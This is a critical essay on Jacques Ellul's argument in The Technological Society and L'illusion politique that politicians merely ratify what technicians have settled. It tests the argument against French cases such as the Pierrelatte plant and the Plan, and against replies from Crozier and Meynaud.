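# Ellul's thesis that technical necessity reduces political decision to ratification

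## Ellul, technique and what he counted as a political decision

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French historian of institutions and a lay theologian who taught for most of his career at Bordeaux. He is best known for his theory of *technique* in modern society, part of which concerns government. In *L'illusion politique* (1965), Ellul argued that politicians seldom make the decisions they sign. By the time a serious question reaches a minister, specialists have worked out what is feasible and efficient, and usually only one option remains that anyone could reasonably defend. Technical necessity is this lack of defensible alternatives. The minister then ratifies the remaining option, which means formally approving something he or she did not shape and would have approved whatever his or her goals. Ellul's own, harsher term for such acts is "pseudo-decisions".

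Ellul came to this view as a jurist, a reader of Marx and a disappointed activist (Elwell, 2026, *Technique and Control*). He grew up poor in Bordeaux, discovered Marx as a student in 1930, converted to Christianity in 1932 and wrote his doctoral thesis on the *mancipium*, the Roman institution that put one person in the legal power of another. In 1940 the Vichy government, which ran the unoccupied part of France, dismissed him from his university post. He was a foreigner's son and had told a group of Alsatian students not to trust Marshal Pétain, the head of that government. He spent the rest of the war about fifty kilometres from Bordeaux, raising sheep, growing potatoes and carrying messages between Resistance groups. At the Liberation he and his comrades hoped to rebuild the economy on cooperative lines, but General de Gaulle brought back the old parties. In 1947 Ellul gave up politics,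 convinced that political action could not change society.

Ellul formed that conviction seven years before the first of the two books relevant here. The theory may partly reflect his own disappointment, though that would not make it wrong. He also remained active in public life. He sat on the national council of the French Reformed Church, worked with young delinquents from about 1958 to 1976, and from 1968 campaigned against the spread of nuclear power stations.

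The earlier book, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), sets out the general theory. Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American institute, and Knopf published it in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, with a foreword by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, links its gloom to the early 1950s, when Ellul wrote it, with the war still recent and the nuclear arms race under way. *L'illusion politique* applies the theory to the state. Konrad Kellen's English translation appeared in 1967 as *The Political Illusion*.

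### Technique, technicians and politicians

Elwell quotes the 1964 edition's definition of technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development and in every field of human activity. This includes machines, but also ways of assessing taxes, police procedures and advertising campaigns. In *Perspectives on Our Age* (2004), a book that grew out of a 1979 Canadian radio series, Ellul explains how he arrived at such a broad concept. He had found the same drive for rationality and efficiency in the administration, law and science of the eighteenth century as in its workshops, and he concluded that the Industrial Revolution was one instance of a larger change. Ellul also warns that French distinguishes *technique* from *technologie*, but translators tend to render both as "technology".

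Much of Ellul's argument rests on his definition of technique. If one method is the most efficient available, choosing another looks like an error, when it might otherwise have looked like a preference. But efficiency is relative to a purpose, so whether there is a single best method depends on whether people agree on what the method is for, which the definition leaves open.

Ellul uses "technician" just as broadly, for both those who prepare a question for decision and those who carry the decision out, so the word covers economists, planners and administrators as well as engineers. For finer distinctions he refers readers to the political scientist Jean Meynaud, whose *La Technocratie* had appeared in 1964. Meynaud distinguishes specialised technicians, "generalists" who combine the specialists' work into a single view, and experts. Ellul adds elsewhere in his book that an expert in the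 narrow sense is someone the state calls in occasionally for an opinion on an uncertain matter, whereas a technician may hold a permanent post.

Ellul defines a politician as anyone who engages in politics, by which he means action on the public interests that the state manages and represents. This includes steering the community, trying to influence how it is steered, and competing as groups that claim to have solutions. A good politician, in his view, takes account of both facts and opinions and finds an answer that most people can accept and that leaves room for the future to develop. Ellul says expressly that this need not be the strictly efficient answer, whereas a technician decides on efficiency alone.

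### The France of the Plan

Ellul took most of his cases from post-war France, which suited his thesis. Under the Fourth Republic (1946–1958), parliament formed and brought down more than twenty governments while the senior civil service remained in place. A planning commission drew up multi-year targets for investment and output, known as the Plan, which each cabinet inherited from the last. In 1958, during the Algerian war, de Gaulle returned to power and had a new constitution drafted that moved the initiative from parliament to the executive.

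Ellul thought this changed rather little, though most commentators treated it as a turning point. Pierre Mendès France, prime minister in 1954–55 and later a leading opponent of de Gaulle, disagreed with him about how a republic should work. Yet both men gave technicians the leading role, and according to Ellul they even had the same technicians in mind. Mendès France honoured parliament and de Gaulle held it in contempt, but in Ellul's view it was equally powerless either way.

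Ellul's most detailed example from the nuclear programme was the uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley. By his account, work began in 1955 on the advice of technicians, well before political bodies considered it. Every government until 1958 continued it, especially Guy Mollet's. In the summer of 1962, the same politicians said they opposed the plant because it was militarist.

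Short-lived cabinets could instead explain that continuity. A cabinet that lasts a few months cannot do much about a ten-year project, even if the technicians offer it five designs to choose from. Pierrelatte alone is not enough to tell whether the cabinets were too weak to intervene or had no alternative. Ellul answers that the pattern does not depend on the constitution, because he sees the United States and the Soviet Union moving in the same direction despite their differences. He limits the claim to countries rich enough to have some democracy, a stable administration and developed methods of social and political management.

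The Plan also mattered to Ellul because, by the early 1960s, reformers wanted to make it democratic. Parliament, or even the voters directly, would decide the aims, such as how to divide the national product between consumption and investment, or how long people should work. The planners would then find the means. Ellul thought this was an illusion and devoted an annex to it. His objection follows from his idea of a political decision.

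### Two conditions for a political decision

The first chapter of *L'illusion politique* opens with two traits, choice and duration, that Ellul says people have always recognised in politics but seldom put into words.

Politics exists only when someone makes an effective choice among several solutions. These solutions must actually exist and be possible, but they need not be equally just, efficient or pleasant. As a rule, none is absolutely superior. One person may prefer an option on moral grounds while another prefers its rival because it is useful, so any decision the politician makes can be criticised from a different point of view.

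Ellul illustrates this with a nation crushed by an enemy, such as Poland in 1940, which he says has no political decision to make because it has to accept the victor's terms. The example is a little odd, because Poland's government never accepted Germany's terms. It went into exile after the defeat of 1939 and continued the war from abroad. France, whose defeat in June 1940 Ellul lived through, had at least two options, since Pétain asked for an armistice and de Gaulle left for London to fight on. Supporters of the armistice maintained that nothing else was possible. So even a defeated country may have more options than its leaders admit, and anyone who applies Ellul's test has to ask who is claiming that there is only one.

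Choice also requires the chooser to have some freedom. Ellul's politician has real means of action, can influence public opinion and can vary the elements of a situation. Voters' instructions, the wording of the law and circumstances do not fully constrain him. His decision can be mistaken and still be political, but merely obeying necessity is not a political decision. Ellul compares a politician who only registers what happens to a recording machine.

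For Ellul, a political choice must cover ends and means together, which is why he had so little patience with a democratic Plan. A politician who announces a general aim and leaves the means to "so-called executants" has not, in his view, decided anything. Nobody can seriously choose an end without knowing what the means involve, and the means affect which ends are within reach. He allows that this division of labour may have worked when means counted for less. Many democrats would reply that setting the aim is the political part.

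If politics requires that no option be plainly superior, then a matter stops being political once one option beats the others on every count. Ellul gives this consequence little attention, and it isn't clear that anyone should regret it. Few people want parliament to debate whether a bridge should bear its load. Something is lost only where the options serve different purposes and the technical comparison hides the difference.

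Ellul's less familiar condition for a political decision is duration. The decision must fix the future shape of a people or a government for some time, as a treaty or a new institution does, rather than concern only the event of the moment. He mocks a newspaper headline of 30 June 1962 that placed Algeria, days from independence, at "point zero". He objects that a decision never starts from zero, because it marks a point on a curve and commits those who come after. For the same reason he rejects the idea that government should only carry out the will of public opinion. If each swing of opinion can undo the aims and means settled the day before, there is no policy. He writes that politics has to master time more than people or powers.

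Ellul distinguishes political decision from forecasting. A political scientist says which development is most probable, while a politician makes a forecast and then tries to force the future to conform to it. The politician's hold on the future is temporary, and Ellul does not want politics to freeze a society. He takes from Marx the point that technical and economic progress itself needs a fairly stable legal framework.

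Both traits, he claims, have practically disappeared, or at least tend to. Pierrelatte had duration, since it bound France for years, but according to Ellul no political body ever chose it from among alternatives. Politicians are free to choose in the matters that fill the newspapers, but little of what they decide there binds anybody for long. His chapter title, "The Necessary and the Ephemeral", refers to these two cases. He describes the politician's position in the first case with a term from French administrative law, *compétence liée*, or bound competence. An authority is in that position when the law leaves it no discretion. For example, an official must issue a permit once the applicant meets the conditions, so the official's signature is legally necessary but doesn't express anyone's preference.

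Ellul presents this as a matter of degree. He says that he never denied that political decisions remain possible, and that he does not hold a fatalist or mechanical view of history. He wants to measure how far the constraints have grown, and he claims that they now prevail "most often".

### Why he denied that technicians rule

Ellul rejected the idea that technicians have seized power, saying in the interviews that "the technicians do not hold the power" because in no society do they exercise complete political power as a monarch or an aristocracy once did. *L'illusion politique* describes a gradual shift of responsibilities towards technicians that nobody has plotted and that leaves the form of government unchanged. Ellul also cites the sociologist Theodore Caplow's observation that technicians tend to withdraw into civic apathy, which makes a regime of technicians unlikely.

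The denial is narrower than it sounds, however. In the same passage of the interviews, Ellul describes technical experts as "a new ruling class" whose knowledge is a mystery to outsiders. He calls the result an aristocracy, cites the Yugoslav writer Milovan Djilas on the "new class" of the socialist countries, and sees a trend towards technocracy, especially in the Soviet Union. The denial also depends on how technocracy is defined. Meynaud, whose conclusions Ellul says he shares entirely, holds that technocracy exists as soon as technicians take a direct part in working out decisions and their competence gives them a place in the process of deliberation. By that definition, technocracy was widespread in Ellul's France. Elwell reports that Ellul named technocrats among the things he despised when he spoke of his environmental campaigns.

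Ellul believed in a ruling class of a kind, but he denied that it holds sovereign power, and his thesis about lost choice does not require it to. If an engineer honestly reports that only one design is feasible, she has not chosen that design any more than the minister has, because the calculation leaves neither of them an alternative. If Ellul is right, bringing technicians back under the orders of elected politicians would not restore the choice, because the technicians never had it.

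French publishers have recently returned to Ellul. Caraco (2026), in *Jacques Ellul*, reviews two volumes published that year and edited by the political scientist Patrick Chastenet. One is a 1,216-page anthology that reprints four of Ellul's books, but not *La Technique* or *L'illusion politique*. The other collects the papers of a 2024 colloquium in Bordeaux. Caraco judges that artificial intelligence, of which Ellul saw only the beginnings, fits his definition of technique perfectly. People who set goals for AI systems and let the systems draft the plans still have the final say, as Ellul's ministers did, but it is unclear whether they are deciding anything or ratifying the plans.

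## Ellul's argument that politicians ratify what technicians have settled

Ellul makes part of this argument in the fourth chapter of *The Technological Society*, where he describes the conflict between politicians and technicians. Most of the rest is in the first chapter of *L'illusion politique*, mixed in with the news of 1962 and many quarrels with colleagues. He never set the argument out as a proof, but put in order, the two texts give roughly the following (translations from *L'illusion politique* are the present author's).

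1. A decision is political only if the person who makes it chooses among several possible solutions, and settles ends and means together. (Conceptual.)
2. People no longer share values that a politician could set against the facts. (Empirical.)
3. Competition between states, and voters who punish failure, leave efficiency as the only test of a policy. (Empirical.)
4. In given circumstances one option is the most efficient, or at most a very few are. (Partly conceptual, partly empirical.)
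5. Technicians identify that option, because they prepare the question and will have to carry out the answer. (Empirical.)
6. A politician who departs from their answer takes a personal risk, since public opinion sides with the technician. (Empirical.)
7. Once work has begun, it commits later governments. (Empirical.)
8. So on serious matters politicians ratify, and they choose freely only where little of what they choose will last. (Conclusion.)

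Step 1 defines a word, so no evidence could refute it. Step 4 is close to true by definition for people who agree on the result they want. But efficiency is relative to a purpose, so step 4 depends on the claims in steps 2 and 3 that people have stopped wanting different results, or at least that governments can no longer act on the difference.

### How efficiency became the only test

Ellul borrows from the German sociologist Max Weber the idea of a tension between facts and values. A politician who can appeal to a value that nearly everyone holds can weigh it against the facts. He can refuse a profitable course because it is dishonourable, and the public will understand him. Ellul thinks that by 1965 people had turned their values into facts, so nobody could use them to judge the facts from outside. "Justice" had come to mean happiness through an equal distribution of material goods, "liberty"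 meant a rising standard of living and holidays, and "truth" meant more or less accurate reporting.

Ellul thinks a ruler who drops morality loses room for manoeuvre, though people tend to suppose he gains it. In Ellul's view, circumstances constrain Machiavelli's prince more tightly than they constrained Louis IX, the thirteenth-century king whom the Church made a saint, because a prince who only wants to win has to do whatever wins. Good private convictions wouldn't help a modern minister either, because a value that the public doesn't share gives him nothing to bargain with.

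The point about Machiavelli seems right, and it doesn't depend on modern technique. The claim that shared values have gone is much weaker. Ellul offers no evidence for it beyond his own impression of what people mean by the words, and two of his examples, equal distribution and a rising standard of living, can conflict. A society that wants both still has to decide how much growth it would give up for how much equality, and it can't settle that by calculating efficiency.

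Ellul adds that politicians don't miss the freedom they have lost. In his view, freedom brings painful choices and responsibility, and most people much prefer a clear and inevitable course, as long as they can keep using the language of free choice. If he is right, a minister's sincere belief that she decided something is poor evidence of whether she did, so we have to look at what she could have done.

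Ellul's argument from competition is better. He says that voters in a democracy elect whoever looks able to get a project done, and they don't forgive failure. John II and Francis I of France were both captured in battle, in 1356 and 1525, and both remained king because their subjects judged them by legitimacy and honour. Ellul considers that unthinkable today. He argues that competition between states is even harsher. Once one country adopts the most efficient method, its rivals must follow or collapse, and if they survive for a while, their own citizens, "jealous of prestige and success", will demand the same. So only propaganda can fight propaganda, and only planned growth can compete with a planned economy. States are left with fewer choices, and they suffer sooner for a wrong one.

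This is an argument from selection, like the economist's argument that competition forces firms to minimise costs, and it has the same limits. It works where rivals compete closely and the results are easy to compare, as in an arms race, but much less well for schools or pensions. Governments in France spend well over half of national income and governments in the United States well under half, yet neither country has collapsed or had to copy the other. The prediction about planning also failed. The United States had still not adopted a national plan when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and France's last multi-year Plan ended in 1992. Ellul could answer that markets turned out to be the more efficient technique. If so, the planners of 1965 had not identified the one efficient option, even though by his account every government had to follow them.

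### One reasonable solution

Ellul already makes the central claim in *The Technological Society*. He writes that once the expert has done his work properly, one logical and acceptable solution generally remains. The politician can take it, or he can gamble with his own responsibility by choosing another that is likely to fail. Ellul concludes that the politician no longer has a real choice.

*L'illusion politique* explains how this happens. In Ellul's view, the decisions that commit a nation rarely excite the public. They concern methods of taxation and policing, or whether to get energy from dams or from oil under the Sahara. A minister usually knows little about these subjects, and even a specialist in one depends on colleagues for the rest. He works from a report on which course is the most useful, feasible and efficient. People whose methods hardly differ from one party to the next then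 carry out whatever he decides. At best he can ask an aide which of several variants, all drawn up by other technicians, he should prefer.

Ellul gives his clearest example in an endnote. He cites a January 1963 report from a group that worked on energy policy for the European Communities, and says that its technicians presented governments with a strict choice in which only one decision was reasonable and useful, which they therefore had to take. The six member governments nevertheless went years without a common energy policy, so they were evidently able to decline, though they may have been foolish to do so.

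The word "gamble" implies a choice. The politician Ellul describes in 1954 has alternatives, but could not defend them if they went wrong. If the expert's plan fails, the minister has at least followed the best advice available, whereas he alone is to blame if his own plan fails. A cautious minister may give in to this pressure every time. But its strength depends on how a country assigns blame, which parliaments and newspapers can change, and ministers face it even when the alternatives are technically sound.

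Much of Ellul's argument depends on his claim that public opinion almost always sides with the technician. He says that all the studies of opinion prove this, but he gives no figures. He adds that the public has come to look down on whatever experts can't settle, so the questions left to politicians are few and disappointing. The one relevant poll he describes in any detail fits poorly with his claim about public opinion. In May 1964 the polling institute IFOP found that most French people disapproved of de Gaulle's social and economic policies but meant to vote for him anyway. Ellul uses this to show how incoherent citizens are. Yet he also says that the lasting part of de Gaulle's government simply applied technicians' conclusions, and economic policy surely belonged to that part. On his own account, then, these voters supported the politician even though they disapproved of the technicians'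 work.

Ellul admits that technicians make mistakes ("I have never said that technique was faultless"). His examples are the rush to build dams in France in 1945, the Soviet decision of 1954 to plough up poor land, and a drive to grow maize. But he argues that practically nobody is able to dispute technicians' conclusions, even when they are false. He is concerned with the process that subordinates the political decision to the technical assessment, whether or not the assessment is any good.

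The defence weakens Ellul's thesis more than he seems to notice. If the report was wrong, the recommended option was not the only feasible one, and the minister followed it because he trusted it or had nobody who could check it. Technical necessity would bind even a minister who understood everything, but a second competent team could free one who merely defers. The Soviet examples are also badly chosen. The ploughing campaign of 1954 and the maize drive were Nikita Khrushchev's personal causes, so they are at least as much a politician's errors as a technician's. A few pages later, Ellul complains that Khrushchev made rash decisions against the technicians' advice.

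### When the experts disagree

Experts often make different recommendations, but Ellul calls it fallacious to say that the politician then decides. The politician still works within a framework that technicians set, and if he takes the choice seriously, he will make it for technical reasons, asking another technician to judge which proposal is "the most technical".

Technicians sometimes do settle a question and leave politicians only to ratify the answer, and nobody loses by it. If two engineers disagree about the load on a dam and a third finds an arithmetical error, the minister has nothing to choose. But experts also disagree because the evidence is thin, and then a third expert only adds another opinion. Somebody has to choose that expert, decide what to ask, and decide when to stop asking. A minister who knows the expert's leanings can get the answer he wants and present it as technical.

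The reply is weakest when people disagree about what the project is for. In Ellul's example of dams against Saharan oil, a dam floods a valley and then yields power at home for decades. The oil might come sooner, but it tied France to a territory at war. One adviser cares about cost over ten years, another about security of supply, and a third about the people in the valley. All three can be right in their calculations. Asking which of them is the most technical makes no sense until someone has decided how much each concern matters, and a technician who decides that on the minister's behalf has made the political choice for him.

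Ellul's argument survives only as a claim about habit. Ministers may pass a dispute about purposes to another expert because that is safer than taking responsibility for it, but he doesn't describe a single minister doing so. Meynaud had listed arbitration between rival experts among the tasks that need political sense. Ellul answers that the trend is what matters, and that even where everything is ambiguous, people now look for technical ways to remove the ambiguity. He may be right about the trend, but he concedes that the ambiguity is still there.

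### Pierrelatte

A technical programme takes years, and each part depends on the others. Ellul infers that no change of government, or even of regime, can alter what has been done or what has to follow from it. His main example is Pierrelatte, the uranium enrichment plant that technicians started and one cabinet after another continued.

Some details of Ellul's account complicate his argument. He says that parliament never really debated the plant, but also that a debate was possible. He says it didn't happen because the public had no practical way of getting the facts and politicians could not argue the technical side. He finds it revealing that Mendès France complained only that the government had left Pierrelatte out of the Plan. Mendès France did not ask why the deputies had been powerless. In 1962, politicians who had themselves kept the plant going attacked it as militarist. Ellul answers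 that such a plant isn't military in itself, because no clear line separates peaceful operations from military ones. He says that a government of any political colour "cannot modify what has been started".

But France had other options in 1955. The reactors it was then building ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, and its first atomic bomb, tested in 1960, used plutonium from reactors of that kind. The United States was willing to sell enriched fuel for civilian reactors that needed it. Building a large enrichment plant made sense if France wanted hydrogen bombs or refused to depend on American fuel. Many French people held these respectable aims, but neither physics nor economics required them, and a government that did not share them could have done without Pierrelatte.

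If Ellul has the dates right, technicians acted on a view of France's place in the world before any minister had adopted it. They had effective control over the decision, which economists call real authority, while ministers kept the right to make it, called formal authority. This is a serious complaint about how France was governed, but it differs from technical necessity because someone chose and could have chosen otherwise.

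The later cabinets faced a different choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant costs 100 and a government values it at 60. That government would never start it. But if its predecessors have already spent 50, finishing costs another 50 and yields something worth 60, so the same government, with the same opinions, ought to finish without anyone having deceived or overruled it. A politician who opposed Pierrelatte on principle could therefore have voted in good faith to continue it, and Ellul's contempt for the politicians who changed sides in 1962 may be a little hasty.

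This is the soundest part of his case, and it explains why early decisions deserve more attention than they get. But the lock-in only moves the choice to an earlier date, when none of the 100 had been spent. It also does not last forever. France, for example, stopped making highly enriched uranium at Pierrelatte in 1996.

Ellul extends the point to cases where ideology should have mattered more. He writes that a right-wing government has to accept social security and the nationalisations it inherits, and he thinks Britain's attempt to turn back shows how powerless political decisions have become. The record on nationalisation does not support him. British Conservatives began selling off the steel industry in 1953, Labour renationalised it in 1967, and the Conservatives sold it again in 1988. The French state nationalised the bank Société Générale in 1945 and sold it in 1987. Social security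 has lasted, as he expected, but it has millions of beneficiaries whose votes would protect it even if no administrator had ever called it efficient.

### Do politicians keep the ends?

The most common objection to this argument is that technicians deal only with means and leave the ends to parliament or the voters, which is the idea behind the democratic Plan. Ellul calls this idea "terribly illusory" and answers it at three levels.

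Ellul argues that nobody can reopen the broad aims of policy, such as rapid economic growth, the satisfaction of collective needs, and aid to underdeveloped countries. At the practical level, decisions depend on what the country can finance and build, which technicians determine. Between these levels, the politician meets social trends such as the growth of cities, which he can only register. When he tries to rank several desirable aims, the strongest argument is the technical order of the work. For example, if Pierrelatte must come first, it is because its output will make something else possible, which will lead to something else again.

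The annex on democratising the Plan describes further limits on political choice. Each plan starts from what the last one achieved. Schools and universities have to know fifteen years ahead what kinds of worker the economy will need, and Ellul thinks the forecasts leave no room for opinion. Since every part of a plan depends on the rest, parliament can accept or reject it but cannot sensibly amend it. When something unexpected happens, like the bad harvest of 1963 or the arrival of the French settlers from Algeria, only the technicians can adjust the plan in time. Ellul also describes the deputy who joins a planning commission to keep an eye on the experts. At first the deputy doesn't dare to argue, and by the time he has become competent, some years later, he thinks as they do.

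The reply about top-level aims is the weakest. People can agree that growth is good and still disagree about how fast the economy should grow and who should benefit, and governments fight elections over such questions. The aims are also less secure than Ellul thought. In 2025, for example, the United States closed its main foreign aid agency.

Feasibility rules out some options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones politicians choose. What a country can finance also depends partly on how much it is willing to tax, which is plainly a political question.

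The order of the work decides priorities only where one project needs another. Three projects, A, B and C, can be done in six possible orders. If B needs the output of A, three orders remain (A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B), and somebody still has to decide whether C comes first, second or last. Only one order would remain if a chain of dependencies linked all the projects. Ellul would have to show that most of what a government does is linked in this way, but he shows this for only some of it.

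An example in Ellul's own annex weakens his argument. One reformer, M. Halff, had proposed that the planners draw up five or six outline plans and let parliament choose. Ellul objects that a law of August 1962 named five basic points to be settled, and that even two possibilities for each would produce twenty-five outlines (in fact thirty-two, since each point doubles the number). He says parliament could never discuss so many, and that if the planners cut them down to five, they have made the choice that matters. This is a good objection to M. Halff, but it assumes that there are dozens of possible plans, whereas technical necessity would leave only one. In this example, parliament is limited by its time and by the power of whoever prepares the shortlist.

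The three levels rest on the claim in step 1 that ends and means can be separated only artificially in politics. Ellul makes a good argument for this, that nobody can seriously choose an end without knowing what it requires. In the annex he adds that when a planner translates a citizen's wish into working hours and investment figures, the wish changes, and the citizen may not recognise the result.

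Ellul illustrates the point about cost with the fourth week of paid holiday, which the French were debating in January 1963. The demographer Alfred Sauvy wrote two articles in the newspaper *Sud-Ouest* explaining that a longer holiday would mean, for instance, fewer new homes or classrooms. In a small private inquiry among ordinary readers of the paper, Ellul found that 3 per cent had read both articles, though he doesn't say how many people he asked. Sauvy admitted that two articles could not set out all the terms of the choice. People asked only whether they would like another week off will say yes, and it is hard to argue that they have then chosen holidays over classrooms.

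This seems right, and it is the best reason for doubting that someone who only sets goals is in charge. But it also damages the rest of the argument. If nobody can settle the means without partly settling the ends, technicians can't either. Their one reasonable solution will already contain a judgement about what is worth having, and a politician who judges differently has a good reason to refuse it. Ellul relies on ends and means being inseparable to reject politicians' claim to control the ends, but he has to treat them as separable to accept technicians' claim to have found the most efficient means. These positions are consistent only if everybody already shares the same ends, which brings the argument back to step 2 and its thin evidence.

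### The necessary and the ephemeral

Ellul grants that politicians vote, sign manifestos, form alliances, discuss budgets and appoint officials, and that some of these small decisions express real preferences and even inventiveness. But he argues that necessity dictates the serious decisions, and that the brilliant ones that seem free don't last. Like a cork on a river, he says, a politician can move left or right and even upstream for a moment, and so never notices the current.

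Ellul uses "ephemeral" to describe governing by the day's news, as well as to mean short-lived. Public opinion, he argues, forms only around current events. A politician knows that people will question him about what happened yesterday, so he has to take a position on that. If he asks for three months to think, the public is scandalised, because it treats topical problems as urgent. When the next event arrives, people forget the last one and whatever the government decided about it. So even here the politician is less free than he looks. He often makes decisions to please his group or satisfy opinion, and if he tries to escape opinion, he usually falls back on the technicians.

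A single decision can be both necessary and ephemeral. Ellul's example is the French Community, the association that de Gaulle's constitution created in 1958 between France and its African territories. He says anyone could see that France was giving way to a situation it could not change, and that the arrangement was only a stage toward something else. He allows that it may have been useful to ease the transition, but he mocks the pomp. Most of the territories became independent in 1960.

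Ellul predicts that, on the purely political level, little will remain of de Gaulle's spectacular decisions. The electoral laws that favoured the regime, the "pseudo-presidential" system, the governing party, the weakness of parliament and the decisions in foreign policy would all disappear with de Gaulle. In Ellul's view, such decisions might at most delay what was coming anyway.

Ellul was right about Britain, which joined the European Economic Community in 1973, ten years after de Gaulle vetoed its entry and four years after de Gaulle left office. But Ellul was badly wrong about the constitution, which has outlived de Gaulle by more than half a century, with its strong presidency and subdued parliament. François Mitterrand, who attacked the system in a 1964 book as a permanent coup d'état, later governed under it for fourteen years.

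The decision Ellul missed meets both of his conditions for a political decision, choice and duration. In October 1962 de Gaulle asked voters to approve the direct election of the president. The Conseil d'État, the state's highest legal advisers, had told him that his procedure was unconstitutional, and most of the parties opposed him. He could have dropped the idea or taken it to parliament, and no calculation of efficiency required it. He went ahead against expert advice, and his decision has shaped French politics ever since. He made it while Ellul was collecting material to show that such decisions had all but vanished. Rules about who gets to decide may be a large exception to Ellul's thesis, because they last and technicians have no method for finding the most efficient one.

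### Higher necessities

Ellul anticipates counterexamples and lists several: Yugoslavia's departure from the Soviet camp, politicians' patient building of a European community, Britain's choice about whether to join it, and France's own decision about China. "It would be easy for me", he writes, to point to higher necessities that imposed these choices. He then falls back on his usual qualifications, that he is no fatalist and speaks only of most cases.

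Ellul's qualifications seem sincere, but his remark about higher necessities takes back much of what they concede, because anyone who can always appeal to a deeper necessity never has to count a decision as free. In his treatment of Europe, the thesis holds whatever a politician does. A politician who fights for European unity is serving something that the facts are bringing about "mechanically", a little sooner or later. One who blocks it, "as in France today", is making an absurd decision that delays the movement.

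The European Defence Community shows the weakness of this kind of argument. It was a plan for a common European army that would include German soldiers, and the French parliament rejected it in 1954. Ellul says that governments had to take the matter up again at once under another name, "to arrive at the same result", and that the technicians won after all through the Paris agreements later that year. Those agreements rearmed West Germany inside the Western alliance, but with a national army instead of the common European one the parliament had voted on. The results are the same only if both are described loosely as German rearmament.

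Algeria, the gravest question in French politics when Ellul was writing, is even harder to fit to his idea of necessity. He concedes that the technicians had no answer to it, and he says that politicians are strangely helpless without an expert report to shelter behind. Yet he maintains that every decision about Algeria was the result of necessity. In his view, those who called for peace from the start were only calculating where events would lead, and they overlooked the 70 per cent of French people who in 1956, and still in 1958, firmly wanted to keep Algeria. This may be a fair account of how the war ended, but the constraints it describes came from a rebellion, an army and an electorate. Politicians have always faced such constraints, so the case does not show that technicians now decide what ministers sign.

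Ellul also grants that politicians sometimes overrule their experts. Besides Algeria and Khrushchev, he mentions a reform in the running of social security and the loi Barangé, a French law of 1951 that gave public money to families with children in private as well as state schools. He responds by asking whether these were successes. The question is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether politicians can overrule technicians. If those who do so usually fail, that is a reason to listen to technicians, not evidence that defying them is impossible, and a minister who listens because the advice is good has still made a decision.

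Without the higher necessities, Ellul is left with the claim that independent political decisions are becoming rarer. He says they were once so common that nobody thought of citing examples. To test this, someone would have to take the lasting decisions of two periods and count how many were made by leaders with more than one defensible option. Ellul does this for neither period. Nearly all his cases come from about fifteen years of French and Soviet history, and his picture of the freer past rests on a few kings.

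Ellul teases the reader in a footnote at the end of his discussion of necessity. He says he could have made his argument sound agreeable by writing that technical decisions limit arbitrary power and reduce the discretion of political chiefs. The reader would be satisfied, he says, though it would be "exactly the same thing". That description fits some of his cases. A minister who has to follow a published calculation that outsiders can check loses some power to be arbitrary, and most citizens would be glad of it. But at Pierrelatte, by his own account, hardly anybody outside the programme could check anything, so the people who ran it gained the discretion that ministers lost.

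## Replies from Ellul's contemporaries: Crozier, Meynaud, Schelsky and Habermas

The engineers at Pierrelatte could make their own decisions because hardly any outsiders understood their work. Michel Crozier, a French sociologist who studied large organisations from the inside, argued in *Le Phénomène bureaucratique* (1964) that experts soon lose this kind of advantage. Ellul quoted his argument at length the following year to refute it.

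### Do experts keep their power?

Crozier argues that real power in an organisation belongs to whoever decides the matters nobody can predict. He calls this "ultimate power", and Ellul, reporting him, equates it with political power proper. Experts share in it as long as they alone can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose only one economist at the ministry can estimate how much steel the country will need in five years. The minister has to wait for her estimate and can't easily contradict it. But if her method works, she and her colleagues will turn it into rules and programmes that people with much less training can apply, and then the ministry can replace her. Crozier concludes that experts are powerful only "on the front of progress", and that in a fast-changing society they keep losing power through their own success.

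Crozier drew part of his evidence from the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly. Fixed rules governed almost everything there except machine breakdowns, so the maintenance workers who repaired the machines had far more influence than their rank suggested. They also kept written repair instructions from others. This is a problem for his prediction, because experts who see that a manual would make them replaceable have good reason not to write one.

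Ellul answers that Crozier has described only the outside expert. Once a technique becomes reliable, the state hires the people who practise it, and they take part in every decision instead of an occasional one. This is how economic forecasting produced a permanent body of planners. Ellul thinks forecasting also became harder for outsiders to understand as it improved, so a planner's method is as mysterious to a minister as any expert's knack. If experts in one field do become superfluous, he adds, the state will need new ones in another, and the minister will depend on them instead.

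Ellul is probably right that the state would employ more and more technicians, but being present at every decision wouldn't give them power over it. A planner who applies a published formula may attend all the meetings, but by Crozier's definition she has no power, because a colleague can catch her if she bends the result. Ellul had a better reply available, because his own theory doesn't require technicians to have power. If anyone can repeat a calculation and it leaves only one option, neither the planner nor the minister has a choice. Crozier may have shown that experts lose power over a decision, but it doesn't follow that politicians regain it.

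Politicians would recover the power to decide only if new uncertainties kept appearing, as Crozier believed they would. Events after 1965 supported him on this point. French planners based the Sixth Plan, for 1971–75, on growth of nearly 6 per cent a year, and the oil crisis of 1973 upset their figures. But President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing responded to the economic trouble in 1976 by making an economics professor, Raymond Barre, his prime minister, which Ellul could fairly have cited as support for his own thesis.

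Crozier and Ellul also disagreed about what happens when the system fails. Crozier defined a bureaucracy as an organisation that can't correct itself in the light of its errors, which would give politicians a chance to act. Ellul replied in an endnote that a bureaucratic state can reform itself and remain just as bureaucratic.

### Politicians without experts

Jean Meynaud, whose account of technocracy Ellul had adopted, was a more sympathetic critic. He granted that politicians often can't follow the reasoning behind a technical report. He thought a state could train its administrators to follow it but couldn't demand the same of politicians. He also found that the planning reforms tried so far had strengthened the technicians.

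Meynaud thought that politicians kept an independent power to decide. He pointed to the easing of social tensions, the status of church schools and decolonisation, where no technical discipline could determine what a government should do. He also pointed to the European Defence Community, over which parliament defeated the technicians.

Ellul thinks these cases show instead how helpless politicians are without an expert report. Meynaud had noticed that politicians consult technicians even when they don't need to, and Ellul thinks that people with this habit don't know what to do without their usual adviser. He adds that where technicians have no answer, other necessities take over. In Algeria, he says, every attempt at an original solution between 1956 and 1960 failed.

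This answer doesn't work. Ellul himself says freedom is painful, so a minister who agonises over Algeria is behaving as a free person would. If he had only one defensible option, he would have little to agonise about. The other necessities don't support Ellul's thesis either, since technicians did not create them. Adding paralysis to his higher necessities only gives him an explanation whether politicians hesitate or act.

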